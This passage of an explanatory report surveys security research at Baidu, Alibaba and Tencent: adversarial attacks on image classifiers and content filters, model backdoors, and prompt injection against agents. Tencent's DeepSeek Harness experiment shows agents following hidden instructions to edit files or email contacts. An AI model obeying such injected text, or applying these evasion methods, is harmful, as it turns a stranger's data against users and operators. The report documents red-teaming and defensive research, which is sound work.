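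*Hack Object Detector is just Like Training Neural Networks*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, explained how X-Lab made such patterns. The researchers kept the weights of a YOLOv2 detector fixed and adjusted a sticker to increase the detector's errors on more than 1,200 pictures of people. They chose the sticker's starting values carefully instead of using the ordinary starting point, an idea borrowed from training networks. This made the sticker work better in front of a real camera, but its colours became more garish.

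### Attacks on cloud image services

X-Lab said that companies get a false sense of security from keeping a model on their own servers, where outsiders can send it pictures but can't see its weights. It tested this claim on four image-labeling services, run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai.

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) started with changes that need no knowledge of machine learning. They took 100 pictures of cats and added noise, rotated them or removed some of the colour. At suitable settings, these changes made the cloud services misclassify almost every picture, except for Amazon's, which misclassified about half.

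They also blended each cat image with a busy background. All four services failed nearly every time when the cat contributed only 10 to 20 per cent of the mixture. That is a very heavy change, although the researchers said a person could still recognise the cat at 20 per cent.

Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, used a more sophisticated transfer attack through a substitute model. Keen had tried this approach on Tesla's wipers, but it needed too many tests. Goodman took ResNet-152, a public network already trained to recognise many kinds of object, and retrained only its last layer. Hao (2020), in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, explained that this layer only had to classify whether a picture showed a cat, and that X-Lab trained it on the same pictures it planned to attack.

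Goodman then used the substitute's weights to create adversarial examples with this objective:

L = class loss + β × feature-map loss

The class loss pushes the substitute towards a wrong answer. The feature-map loss measures how much the picture's features have changed in the network's last convolutional layer, which responds to things like eyes and noses. Many image models build on the same few public networks, so Goodman expected that a picture with badly damaged features would fool the cloud services too.

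This method needed only two queries per picture, whereas an earlier method that relied on querying the target averaged 104,342. Goodman reports a success rate across the services of more than 90 per cent in the abstract, but almost 90 per cent in the conclusion. Hao reports that a rival method, which tries to fool several public networks at once, stayed below 50 per cent on Amazon, Google and Clarifai.

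The figures for Microsoft need correcting because its service recognised only 58 of the 100 unaltered cat images. Any top label other than "cat" counted as a successful attack, so leaving the images unchanged would have scored 42 per cent. The other three services recognised at least 97 of the unaltered images.

The changes could also be quite visible. Goodman accepted pictures with a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels. At that limit, the typical error is about 25 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, compared with one or two steps for the changes to the panda.

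Goodman suggested defences, such as training on adversarial examples and compressing or randomly resizing pictures, but did not mention notifying the four companies. There was no single bug to report, and the attack probably worked on other services built on similar networks.

### Little sign of newer attacks

X-Lab's best-documented work on attacking models dates from 2018 to 2020. By the time the tracking paper appeared at ICLR, two of its authors, Yunhan Jia and Tao Wei, listed affiliations outside Baidu. There is little sign of new research on model attacks from Baidu's security teams in 2025 or 2026.

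The material found concerns defence. Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu's Large‑Model Security Guard Won Vivo's Top Security Partner Award* (2025) reports that the phone maker Vivo gave Baidu Security an award at a 2025 developer conference for a product that protects large AI models running on devices. The product filters content, detects attacks and includes a system for evaluating models.

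## Alibaba Security's adversarial research and the public contests

One Alibaba team attacked hardware first. The company's security researchers then worked mainly on defence, because sellers, buyers and people running bots had a financial reason to deceive its models. They later helped run contests in which outsiders carried out the attacks.

### Disturbing motion sensors with sound

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) presented *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices* at the Black Hat conference in July 2017, where Keen explained its first Tesla attack. They used ultrasound to feed false movement data to phones, virtual-reality headsets and a drone. Three of the five researchers worked at Alibaba Security.

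The gyroscope in a phone contains a tiny mass that vibrates on springs. When the phone turns, the mass also moves sideways, and the chip measures that motion to work out how fast the phone is turning. Sound close to the mass's natural frequency can push it sideways too. Normally the sideways motion is A cos(ω₀t), where ω₀ is the frequency of the vibration and A depends on the rotation. The chip multiplies this by 2 cos(ω₀t) and filters out the fast part of the result, which leaves A. If sound of frequency ωᵤ moves the mass instead, with strength Aᵤ and phase φ, the same calculation gives:

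output = Aᵤ cos[(ω₀ − ωᵤ)t − φ]

A sound one cycle per second away from ω₀ therefore produces a false rotation that swings back and forth once a second. If the frequencies match, the false rotation is steady, and the attacker can reverse it by changing the sound's phase. Earlier researchers had used sound to disable gyroscopes and to control accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. The Alibaba team went further by using sound to control a gyroscope. The parts for the attack cost about $28 with a cheap signal generator.

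In the abstract, Wang and colleagues wrote that a self-balancing vehicle would lose its balance "as soon as we 'pull the trigger'". But VRROOM's *Chinese Researchers Hack VR To Make You Sick* reports that the vehicle's metal casing blocked the sound, so the team had to put the emitter inside. The slides list long-range attacks as future work.

The team said it was interested in the security of AI and connected devices, but this attack involved no machine learning. None of its members co-wrote any of the later Alibaba papers discussed below, so the talk is weak evidence that Alibaba's hardware hackers became its AI researchers.

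### Why a marketplace attracts adversarial inputs

Sellers of slimming products or supplements can sell more by making claims that Chinese advertising law forbids. To get these claims past a filter, they misspell or split words, use slang and emojis, and crop or blur pictures. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EVADE-Bench*, distinguish this from conventional adversarial attacks because the seller hides the violation itself instead of adding noise to make a model err. In practice the two are similar, because the seller wants a listing that customers understand but a model misclassifies. Sellers can find one by trial and error without knowing any machine learning.

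Merchants interviewed for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) said that buyers, too, used AI for fraud, faking pictures of defects such as leaking liquid to claim refunds. The pictures fooled both automated classifiers and human reviewers. The interviews can't establish how common this fraud is.

Alibaba also sold image filtering as a cloud service, which outsiders could test. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports black-box attacks on filters for pornographic pictures. One attack succeeded 34 per cent of the time against Baidu's filter and 19 per cent against Alibaba's, where the successful attempts changed an average of 142 pixels out of about 50,000. Another succeeded about 40 per cent of the time against both.

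### CAPTCHAs that attack the solver

Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as reading distorted letters, to keep out bots. As machine learning improved, bots became able to solve them. Designers could distort the letters further, but this also made them harder for people to read.

*Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding small perturbations that people can tolerate but that make a bot's model fail. This swaps the usual roles, making the website the attacker and the bot's owner the defender. The website doesn't know which model the bot uses, so it has to rely on a transfer attack. The perturbations also have to survive any cleaning of the image before the bot reads it.

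The team, from Zhejiang University and two American universities, built a system with nine solvers and ten such cleaning methods, including blurring and conversion to pure black and white. They reported much better security with similar ease of use. However, their text tests used single handwritten digits from a standard research collection, which are simpler than the strings of letters on real websites.

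Alibaba took up the same idea. A summary of Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI* credits the company's Turing Lab with CAPTCHAs whose perturbations "dramatically reduce automated solving rates", but gives no figures. The most relevant research paper, *Text Captcha Is Dead* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2020), reports on a large-scale deployment. Its authors include Yuefeng Chen and Yuan He of Alibaba and members of the Zhejiang team. They criticised some earlier adversarial CAPTCHAs for requiring advance knowledge of the solver's model.

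A bot's owner can respond by collecting the new CAPTCHAs and training a solver on them. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* that bot owners could use defences developed for ordinary image models in this way. The website can then change its perturbations, so neither side gains a permanent advantage. Perturbations also do nothing against operators who pay people to solve the puzzles.

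### Disguised Chinese words

In *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020), researchers from Alibaba, Zhejiang University and two other universities sorted the many ways to disguise a Chinese word into six kinds. A writer can insert a meaningless symbol, spell the word in pinyin (Chinese in the Latin alphabet), split a character into its parts, use its traditional form, replace it with one that looks similar, or replace it with one that sounds similar. For example, a writer can disguise 赌博, "gambling", by replacing 赌 with 堵, which means "block" but looks much the same. More than 98 per cent of the real disguised posts the team examined fitted one of the six kinds.

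A typical filter represents each character as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. Those numbers carry no information about a character's shape or sound, so the filter can't tell that 堵 is standing in for 赌. TextShield deals with this in three steps:

1. A translation model, built like those that translate between languages, turns the disguised text back into ordinary Chinese. The team trained it on two million pairs of disguised and original sentences for each task.
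2. The program describes each character by its meaning, its appearance and its sound. It gets the appearance from a small picture of the character and the sound from the pinyin.
3. A classifier combines the three descriptions and decides whether the text is abusive or pornographic.

The second step matters because the first, the translation model, corrected more than 60 per cent of inserted symbols but fewer than 30 per cent of sound-alike characters.

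The team tested the system on 4,000 disguised posts from Chinese social media, half abusive and half pornographic. Ordinary classifiers caught 33 to 50 per cent of them, and the full system caught 85 to 94 per cent. On undisguised text, its accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

For a harder test, the researchers adapted TextBugger, a black-box attack designed for English. It checks how a filter's confidence changes to find the most important words, tries several disguises for each, and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. They ran it against TextShield and four commercial filters, including Alibaba's own:

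| Filter | Attack success, abuse | Attack success, pornography |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba GreenNet | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 93.8% | 89.7% |
| Huawei Moderation | 88.8% | 81.4% |
| Netease Yidun | 90.3% | 81.8% |
| TextShield (one version) | 21.9% | 23.6% |

The comparison probably makes TextShield look better than it is, because the researchers trained it on posts from the same collections as the test posts and taught the translation model the same six disguises that the attack used. This objection applies less to the result on real disguised posts. Li and colleagues said they were adding TextShield to GreenNet.

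### The contest that Google started

Researchers who test their own defence also choose the attacks, so they may miss one that would break it. A contest brings in attackers who want the defence to fail. Google's AI research group, Google Brain, organised one for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its three tracks. In the first, teams wrote programs to make image classifiers give any wrong label. In the second, the programs had to make them give a particular wrong label. In the third, teams built classifiers to resist both kinds of attack.

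The organisers received 263 final entries and ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images. The most an attack could change each colour value varied by image, from 4 to 16 steps on the 255-step scale. The attackers didn't know which defences they would face, so they needed transfer attacks.

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attack changed the image in many small steps, using these rules:

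g(t+1) = μ·g(t) + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + α·sign(g(t+1))

Here x is the image, J is the model's error and ∇J is its gradient. Dividing by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, keeps a step with a large gradient from dominating the total g. Each step carries over a share μ of the earlier directions in g, and α is the step size. Without this momentum, repeated steps tend to exploit quirks of the attacker's model, and the image often fails to fool other models. TSAIL also attacked several models at once, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

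TSAIL's defence labelled 95 per cent of the altered images correctly on average, but only 12 per cent against the attack that worked best on it. The entry with the best worst-case result labelled 54 per cent correctly and finished 24th. A real attacker can try different methods and use whichever works, so the worst case is a better guide to security than the average that decided the prizes.

### The rerun at a hacking event

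The following year the contest moved to GeekPwn, the hacking event run by Keen Team's founder, Wang Qi, and was called the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). Ian Goodfellow, his Google colleague Alexey Kurakin and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, directed it. In 2016 Goodfellow had shown GeekPwn's audience the panda image that a classifier labeled a gibbon, according to a sponsored article in TechNode (2018).

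The 2018 contest kept the three tracks but changed the limits. Attackers could change each pixel value by up to 32, twice the old maximum, but had one second per image instead of five. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) explain how they won both attack tracks under these rules. In a practice round, they first tried TSAIL's 2017 method with eight models, cutting the iterations from ten to seven to save time, and came seventh.

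They then switched to an adversarial transformation network, an idea that another team had used to finish fourth in 2017. This is a neural network that takes an ordinary picture and produces an altered one. Training it against eight classifiers is slow, but this happens before the contest, and the finished network needs only one quick pass for each picture. The network they used had learned to make changes of up to 16 steps, so they simply doubled its changes to reach 32. Their tests on 1,000 images gave these error rates:

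| Model or defence | TSAIL's 2017 method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet, an ordinary classifier | 92.9% | 100% |
| Best defence of 2017 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Second-best defence of 2017 | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| A new defence by the winners | 60.8% | 66.7% |

The NASNet results are the clearest evidence of transfer, because neither attack was built using that classifier. The two defences from 2017 relied partly on classifiers that both attacks had used. The winners' own defence had a lower error rate under attack, but it sacrificed much accuracy on unaltered pictures, getting 22.2 per cent of them wrong.

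A change of 32 steps is also about 32 times as large as the change to the panda. Sharma and colleagues note that in 2017 this kind of network added patterns like jigsaw pieces, and classifiers labelled the altered pictures "jigsaw puzzle" whatever they originally showed. The attack may have worked partly by drawing something the models recognised, as Keen's attack did when a television showed a texture like water drops.

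This simple trick suited the first track, where any wrong label counted as a success. For the second track, the winners returned to the 2017 method. They tested randomly resizing the picture and adding borders during the attack to make it depend less on one model's quirks.

GeekPwn also held a live round in Shanghai on 24 October. GeekPwn (2018) reported that the winning team, IYSWIM, made Amazon's celebrity-recognition service identify the event's host, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger. The announcement didn't say how much the team had altered the picture or how many tries it needed. IYSWIM's two members were a computer-vision specialist at Facebook and a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University.

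Teams called Blade and USTC-ALIBABA received special mentions. Tencent and Alibaba both took part in the live round, so Blade was probably the Tencent team that had found bugs in TensorFlow. Neither name appears among the top five in any of the three online tracks. Although GeekPwn was a hacking event, people trained in machine learning won most of the main prizes.

### Alibaba's contest with Tsinghua

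Alibaba then started running its own contests. In 2019, more than 1,000 teams registered for one linked to the AI conference IJCAI, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer. In 2021, Alibaba Security and Tsinghua's TSAIL group held another in a series called the AI Security Challengers Program. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 1,600 teams took part and submitted over 2,500 entries, about 100 of high quality.

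This time the attacks were white-box. The organisers chose defences that relied on adversarial training, which they considered the most effective approach. They first tested entries on 15 models they had named, then tested the best 100 teams on 15 secret ones, so a team couldn't win by tailoring its attack to known models. The best 20 reached the final, which used the secret models and 20,000 pictures.

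An attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 on small pictures and 4 on larger ones, and could calculate at most 100 gradients per picture on average. Its score was the percentage of pictures the models got wrong, averaged over the 15 models.

The winners scored 51.1, so the defended models still labelled about 49 per cent of the pictures correctly. The attacks caused less damage than the score suggests, because it includes pictures that the models would have got wrong anyway. The defences held up better than most of the nine that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested in 2018, but a filter that was wrong half the time under attack would be little use to a marketplace.

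Only 0.22 points separated first place from sixth. The third-placed team, S3L, said the scores were so close because about half the pictures were easy to attack and about 40 per cent were almost impossible, so the contest depended on the remaining tenth. S3L first attacked each picture with a larger change than the rules allowed, such as twice the limit. If even that failed, it skipped the picture and used its calculations on others. The winning team, green hand, also skipped pictures that seemed too hard, and started each new attempt with large steps that gradually shrank.

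The second-placed team, UM-SIAT, instead dealt with gradients that were too small to use. When a model is very confident, the usual measure of its error can become so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to almost zero. The team restored a usable gradient by dividing the model's outputs by the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score.

These methods mostly made known attacks more efficient. At Pwn2Own, the organiser reports each flaw to the product's maker, who can fix it. The 2021 contest led to no such fixes, and its organisers used the best attacks to build a public benchmark for measuring later defences.

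### Testing language models as filters

Online marketplaces increasingly check listings with language models, including some that can read pictures. *EVADE-Bench*, which first appeared in May 2025 and then at the SIGIR conference in 2026, tested 26 such models on the tricks sellers use to get past these checks. Five of its twelve authors worked at Alibaba, although the paper doesn't name any of the company's security labs.

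The researchers collected 2,833 texts and 13,961 pictures from real shopping sites, covering products such as supplements and supposed aids to growing taller. They gave each model the relevant rules and asked which ones a listing broke. An answer counted as fully correct if it named exactly the right violations, and as partly correct if it named at least one of them. These were the best results when the models received the rules for one type of product at a time:

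| Material | Measure | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Partly correct | DeepSeek-R1, 54.6% | 69.3% |
| Text | Fully correct | GPT-4.1, 31.6% | 57.0% |
| Pictures | Partly correct | Claude 3.7, 58.8% | 69.2% |
| Pictures | Fully correct | GPT-4o, 27.0% | 51.4% |

Xu and colleagues removed every example on which all their trial models agreed, which left the difficult ones, so the low scores don't mean that the models failed on most ordinary listings. The experts' scores suggest that many violations were ambiguous. The models are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

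The paper's findings about how to use the models may stay useful for longer. Clearer categories of rules made the answers more consistent and reduced false alarms. Accuracy also improved when one model described the picture and another applied the rules. Letting Alibaba's own Qwen3 models reason at length before answering hardly helped and made one of them slightly less accurate.

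## Tencent's Zhuque and Xuanwu labs and attacks on language models and agents

Tencent's Security Platform Department set up Zhuque Lab in 2019, the year Keen published its attacks on Autopilot. The lab's *About Us* lists its subjects as language models, agents, the use of AI in security work and the detection of AI-generated content. The lab released the Zhuque AI Detection Assistant, which identifies text and pictures made by AI. It calls the tool accurate but gives no error rates with that description. Error rates matter because a false alarm may mean accusing someone of passing off a machine's work as their own.

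Zhuque's researchers also took an early interest in backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples with the trigger to the training data, or by editing the finished model's file. Editing the file suits hackers because it requires reverse engineering but no training data. In 2020 a researcher known as nEINEI gave a talk on this method at the XFocus security conference.

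### The AI security matrix

The talk is one of more than 100 references in *AISecMatrix*, a catalogue of attacks that Wu, Fan and colleagues compiled from work up to 2020. Zhuque often presents the catalogue as its own, but only half of the 12 named contributors worked there. The other six, including Baoyuan Wu and Yanbo Fan, came from Tencent AI Lab, the company's machine-learning research group. The catalogue lists the AI Lab members by full name and most of the Zhuque members by short usernames such as "vikingli".

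The catalogue follows the pattern of ATT&CK, a widely used list of hackers' techniques that groups them by the stage of a break-in. Wu and colleagues group attacks mainly by the stage of a model's life:

| Stage | Examples of attacks |
|---|---|
| Setting up software and hardware | Flaws in libraries such as OpenCV; badly configured servers; altered chips |
| Collecting data | Misleading training examples; examples that plant a backdoor |
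| Training | Recovering private data from the updates that computers exchange; tampering with settings |
| Deployment | Editing the model's file; recovering training data from the model |
| Use | Adversarial examples, digital or physical; copying a model by sending it many queries |

Other entries cover stealing a model's design. The first reference is the study of TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch that researchers at Qihoo 360 helped write.

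In the entry on model files, Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers flipped just 13 of the 93 million bits in an image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 70 per cent to 0.1 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 categories. They remark that academics rarely discussed such tampering, although it works well in practice. However, it requires much more control over the victim's system than putting a sticker on a road sign.

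According to Tencent Tech's *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix?*, the team spent six months on the matrix and sorted the attacks into well established, still under research, and potential. The sorting helps companies judge which attacks are likely, because the matrix includes both attacks that criminals had already carried out, such as hijacking machine-learning servers to mine cryptocurrency, and ideas that only laboratories had tried.

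It barely covers language models. Wu and colleagues mention attacks on text systems in only one sentence, and the catalogue has no entry for prompt injection, which later became the lab's main concern.

### Three stages of risk

In June 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab's *[Open Source] A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill SKILL* described three stages in how the risks had changed since then.

The first stage concerns the software that runs models. In 2024 and 2025 the lab audited AI tools that were common on companies' internal networks and found serious problems in almost every mainstream one. It reported flaws in PyTorch, Ray, vLLM and Nvidia's Triton, among others. One flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving a language model to many users at once, received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The lab's account does not explain what an attacker needed to exploit it, so, as with Blade Team's TensorFlow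 checkpoint flaw, the score alone is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaw was in practice.

Most of the problems were familiar, such as services that anyone on the network could use without a password. Tencent Zhuque Lab argues that these problems do more damage in AI systems, because someone who takes over the server may also get the private model, the company documents connected to it and a way into other internal systems.

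The second stage began when developers built agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a browser or a program that runs code. These tools let a model act as well as produce text. In its internal exercises, the lab found Tencent agents that could run code without a sandbox, and a single prompt was enough to take control of the underlying server.

In the third stage, companies gave agents authority over their business. The lab's example is a customer-service agent that Meta introduced in 2026 to help people recover accounts. Outsiders could ask it to attach a new email address to somebody else's Instagram account and then reset the password. The affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

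The Instagram case is a weak example of a new kind of attack, because nobody had to disguise anything or confuse the model. The agent could change an address without proof that the person asking owned the account, and a human help desk with the same rules would have had the same problem. The stages also overlap, because an agent that approves refunds still runs on servers with ordinary software flaws.

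### How a sentence becomes an action

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a recipe on a web page. The agent's software fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input, after the user's request. The page's owner has written at the bottom that AI assistants should also add bananas to the reader's shopping list.

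The model receives the request and the page together as text and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the page. It may write the summary and ignore the page's instructions, or it may produce a short command that names the shopping-list tool and the item "bananas". The agent's software carries out such commands automatically, so it adds bananas to the list, although the user never asked for them.

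The ordinary code in this example worked as its programmer intended. The mistake comes from what the model has learned, as with an adversarial example. But the result resembles an exploit, because a stranger's data directs what the computer does. The harm depends on the tools the model can use, ranging from a nuisance if it can only access a shopping list to a possible leak if it can access a company's email system.

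Some attacks need both a misled model and a conventional bug. Microsoft disclosed one in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its free software for building agents. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent call a search tool with specially written text, which the tool ran as code. Microsoft could repair the tool, but the model would remain just as easy to mislead.

Zhuque found a similar weakness in Langflow, another program for building agents. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* explains that one of Langflow's assistants had a model write Python code, then ran that code on the server to check it. Any logged-in user who could influence the model's answer could run their own code there, even without administrator rights.

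### What AI-Infra-Guard tests

Zhuque put many of its checks into AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source testing program also called A.I.G. The first part, like a conventional scanner, looks for model-serving software with known flaws and for services left open to the network. Other parts inspect the add-ons that give an agent new abilities, or try to "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to break its own rules.

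There are two main kinds of add-on. One connects a model to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. The other, called a skill, is a package of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular job. Both can carry hidden instructions as well as malicious code. For instance, a skill for making animated pictures might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to an attacker.

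In September 2025 Tencent Zhuque Lab reported that an automated scan of thousands of MCP projects, taken from public marketplaces and Tencent's own business, had found more than 4,000 problems. Without an exact number of projects, the average number of problems per project can't be calculated. The total also combines code flaws with risks specific to AI, and may include false alarms because the scan was automated. In April 2026 the lab scanned more than 50,000 skills on the ClawHub marketplace and found known malicious skills as well as some that were better hidden.

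The version released in June 2026 is itself a skill, which a developer can add to a coding agent such as Claude Code and start with a one-sentence instruction. It checks which tools and permissions the agent has, chooses tests and writes a report. The live tests for a company's agent use 37 to 49 inputs to try seven kinds of attack, including extracting secret instructions and bypassing permissions. Some inputs repeat the same request in disguises that are increasingly hard to detect. For each successful attack, the report gives the input, the agent's reply and any side effects.

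The program then combines five results into a score. The live tests count for 30 per cent, the protection of assets and of infrastructure for 25 per cent each, the code for 15 per cent and the model itself for 5 per cent. An agent could fail every live test and still score 70 if it passed everything else, so a company that looked only at the total might miss the most urgent problem.

A few dozen test inputs also cannot represent everything an attacker might write. An agent that passes them may still fail against a new input, as a defence against known adversarial examples may. When a developer asks an agent to test itself, the model running the test is also its target. If the model misjudges a malicious instruction during normal work, it may also misjudge it during the test.

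### The DeepSeek Harness test

Zhuque's most detailed published experiment on agents, from August 2026, targeted DeepSeek Harness, free software that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had released as a preview for developers. A harness is a program that feeds text to a model, runs the tools the model calls and keeps a record. Zhuque ran DeepSeek Harness with V4 Flash, a small DeepSeek model, and no additional protection.

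As Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* describes, each run gave the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a page, and hid an unrelated instruction in the material. The researchers varied four things:

- There were 16 places to hide the instruction, including web pages, emails, spreadsheets and skills.
- The material arrived either as plain text or in a real file that the software had to open.
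- There were 35 goals. In 32 of them the agent had to use a sensitive tool, for example to send an email, and in three it only had to write a particular response.
- The researchers worded each instruction in 13 ways, from a plain statement to various disguises.

The total was 16 × 2 × 35 × 13 = 14,560 runs. The harness was real, but the sensitive tools were dummies that recorded what the agent tried to do without sending emails or moving money.

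A set of fixed rules and a language model each assessed every run. The rules checked, for example, whether the agent had called the right tool with the right details, while the language model read the whole record. Complete successes made up 5.6 per cent of the attacks under the rules and 5.3 per cent according to the language model. The results differed more for partial successes, at 2.0 per cent and 7.3 per cent respectively.

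The average combines two very different success rates. According to the language-model judge, attacks succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time when the agent only had to write something and 2.5 per cent when it had to use a tool. Each goal accounted for 416 runs, so the three writing goals produced about 446 successes and the 32 action goals about 333. More than half of the successes therefore came from the writing goals, which would do little harm by themselves. The agent called a sensitive tool 641 times, which suggests that in many cases it began an unwanted action but got the details wrong.

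The success rate depended on how the instruction was written. A plain instruction hidden in text worked 5.7 per cent of the time, again according to the language model. The rate rose to 17.0 per cent when the researchers presented the same goal as the last step of a job already under way, but was 3.4 per cent when they split the instruction into pieces to disguise it.

The route mattered too. These are the rates under the fixed rules for some of the 16 hiding places:

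| Where the instruction was | Plain text | Real file |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Skill | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Translated text | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |

Each figure comes from 455 runs, so a gap of one or two points, like the one for web pages, could easily be chance. The gap for invisible characters, which are codes that a computer reads but a screen does not show, is too large to be easily explained by chance. Tencent Zhuque Lab attributes the differences to the way software opens a file and extracts its contents, which can change what the model receives. A company that tested its agent only by typing text into it would miss attacks that arrive through files.

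The 25.5 per cent figure still needs some caution because it is based only on the rules, which could overcount successful attacks. For one of the disguises, the rules classed 13.6 per cent of attacks as successful, compared with about 9 per cent for the language model. A telltale word in the agent's answer could trigger the rules even when the agent had not done what the attacker wanted.

It is also unclear how often the agent read the hidden instruction. Under the rules, the instruction had some effect in 7.6 per cent of runs, and in another 21.6 per cent it reached the model but achieved nothing. The lab does not say how many of the remaining 71 per cent were refusals and how many were runs in which the text never reached the model. If the text often failed to reach the model, an agent that did read a malicious instruction was more likely to be affected than the average suggests.

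Another reason the average is a poor guide to a determined attacker is that an attacker can pick whatever works best, as in Google's 2017 contest. The researchers also prepared their instructions in advance, whereas an attacker could adapt them to the agent's replies. Attacks might succeed less often against a company that switched on protections Zhuque left off or used a stronger model. The results cover only one model in one early version of the software. The lab also had a commercial interest in the subject, since the article announced a testing feature planned for September. But it published anonymised code and data, which lets others check the figures.

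In one successful run, the agent was summarising a web page and went on to change files in a test folder. In another, it loaded a skill for summarising PDFs and then tried to email a list of contacts. Zhuque illustrated these runs with pictures of a company losing its files and its address book, but neither loss happened.

Zhuque's advice focuses on the moment before a tool runs. DeepSeek Harness lets developers add a guard that can block a command, and no later part of the program can reverse the block. A guard could require the user's consent before the agent emails a new address. Like the route check in the simulated driving systems, this works even if an attacker has manipulated the model. However, frequent requests for consent make an agent less useful.

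### Browsers in the data centre and packages nobody chose

Xuanwu Lab did conventional security research before it studied agents. Its earlier articles deal with flaws in Adobe's PDF reader, the WinRAR compression program and Apple's operating systems. In a white paper on AI web crawlers, the lab's Guancheng Li and Zheng Wang returned to browsers, the usual target at the Pwn2Own hacking contest, because AI companies were now running them in a more dangerous setting.

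When someone asks an AI service to look something up, the service may open web pages in a browser on its own servers, so a malicious page endangers those servers rather than the user's computer. An attacker only needs to get the service to visit a page with an exploit for that browser. If the exploit works, the attacker is inside the company's data centre, perhaps close to other customers' data. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not help, because the attack can work without the model making any mistake.

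Li and Wang tested several large AI products and concluded that the usual protections, installing updates promptly and running the browser in a sandbox, were not enough for browsers used as crawlers. They recommended removing browser functions that a crawler does not need, to leave less code to attack, and isolating the browser while it runs. They also released SEChrome, a free protective layer for crawlers based on Google's Chrome.

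Tianchu Chen, also of Tencent Xuanwu Lab, studied coding agents. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines and left the decisions to the programmer. Newer ones can plan a project, choose its components, edit files and run commands. Chen tested the main tools and found some of their choices unsafe. Chen called one group of these risks "ghost dependencies" (a dependency is an outside package that a program relies on).

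Someone who asks an agent for a working website may never look at the packages the site is built on. If the agent picks one with a known flaw, the flaw can stay in the product for years, even though no attacker sent the agent malicious input. Ordinary tools that check packages against lists of known flaws can catch some of these cases if someone runs them.

### Using AI to find ordinary bugs

Other researchers at Tencent used AI to find flaws in software. Zhuque began building its Blue Team Bot in 2023. (In Chinese security exercises, the "blue team" often plays the attacker.) By its fourth version, the bot used several agents working together, and combined them with fuzzing for some targets.

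In April 2026 Tencent Zhuque Lab announced that the bot had found 33 zero-days, 17 of them critical or high in severity. Eighteen of the 33 were in OpenClaw, a popular free agent program, and others were in Langflow and the Linux kernel. One of the OpenClaw flaws was a simple oversight in which the program blocked one way of reading the server's settings, which can include passwords and keys, but left another open.

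Developers of the affected projects confirmed these 33 flaws, so the evidence for them is much better than for the 4,000 problems in MCP projects. The announcement describes the discoveries as recent and rapid, but two of the Linux flaws have catalogue numbers from 2025, which leaves the speed of the work unclear. The bot also solved 102 of 104 practice tasks in a hacking benchmark from the security company XBOW. Those tasks have known solutions, unlike real programs, which may contain no flaw worth finding.

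Zhuque's researchers did not present the bot as a replacement for experts. People chose to examine OpenClaw because many companies already used it and it handled passwords and permissions. The 18 flaws found in OpenClaw came from following one type of protection through the program, rather than from 18 separate scans. People also set the standard for checking results. The lab noted that some projects had stopped accepting reports or paying rewards for them because AI produced more reports than their volunteers could read.

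A second system, Corvus AI, found a flaw in the Linux kernel. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SCTPhantom* (2026) describes the 18-year-old flaw, which is in the code for SCTP, a method of sending data that lets one connection use several network addresses. The kernel could delete its record of an address but keep using the memory where the record had been. An ordinary user could exploit this to gain root access, and a program in a container, a sealed-off space on a shared server, could use it to escape to the host.

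The team identified the flaw on 12 July 2026 and reported it privately the same day with a tested fix. Three days later, the team had a stable way to gain root access. The fix entered the Linux networking code on 24 July, and the team published its account on 6 August.

It is harder to establish how much of this the AI did. A research plan first specified which parts of SCTP Corvus should examine, and Corvus turned the plan into small experiments. In *CVE-2026-64564*, the notice to other security specialists, Zhang (2026) wrote that Corvus "assisted with source analysis, reproduction, exploit development, and cross-platform validation". Zhang thus credits Corvus with a large share of the work, but not with an independent discovery.

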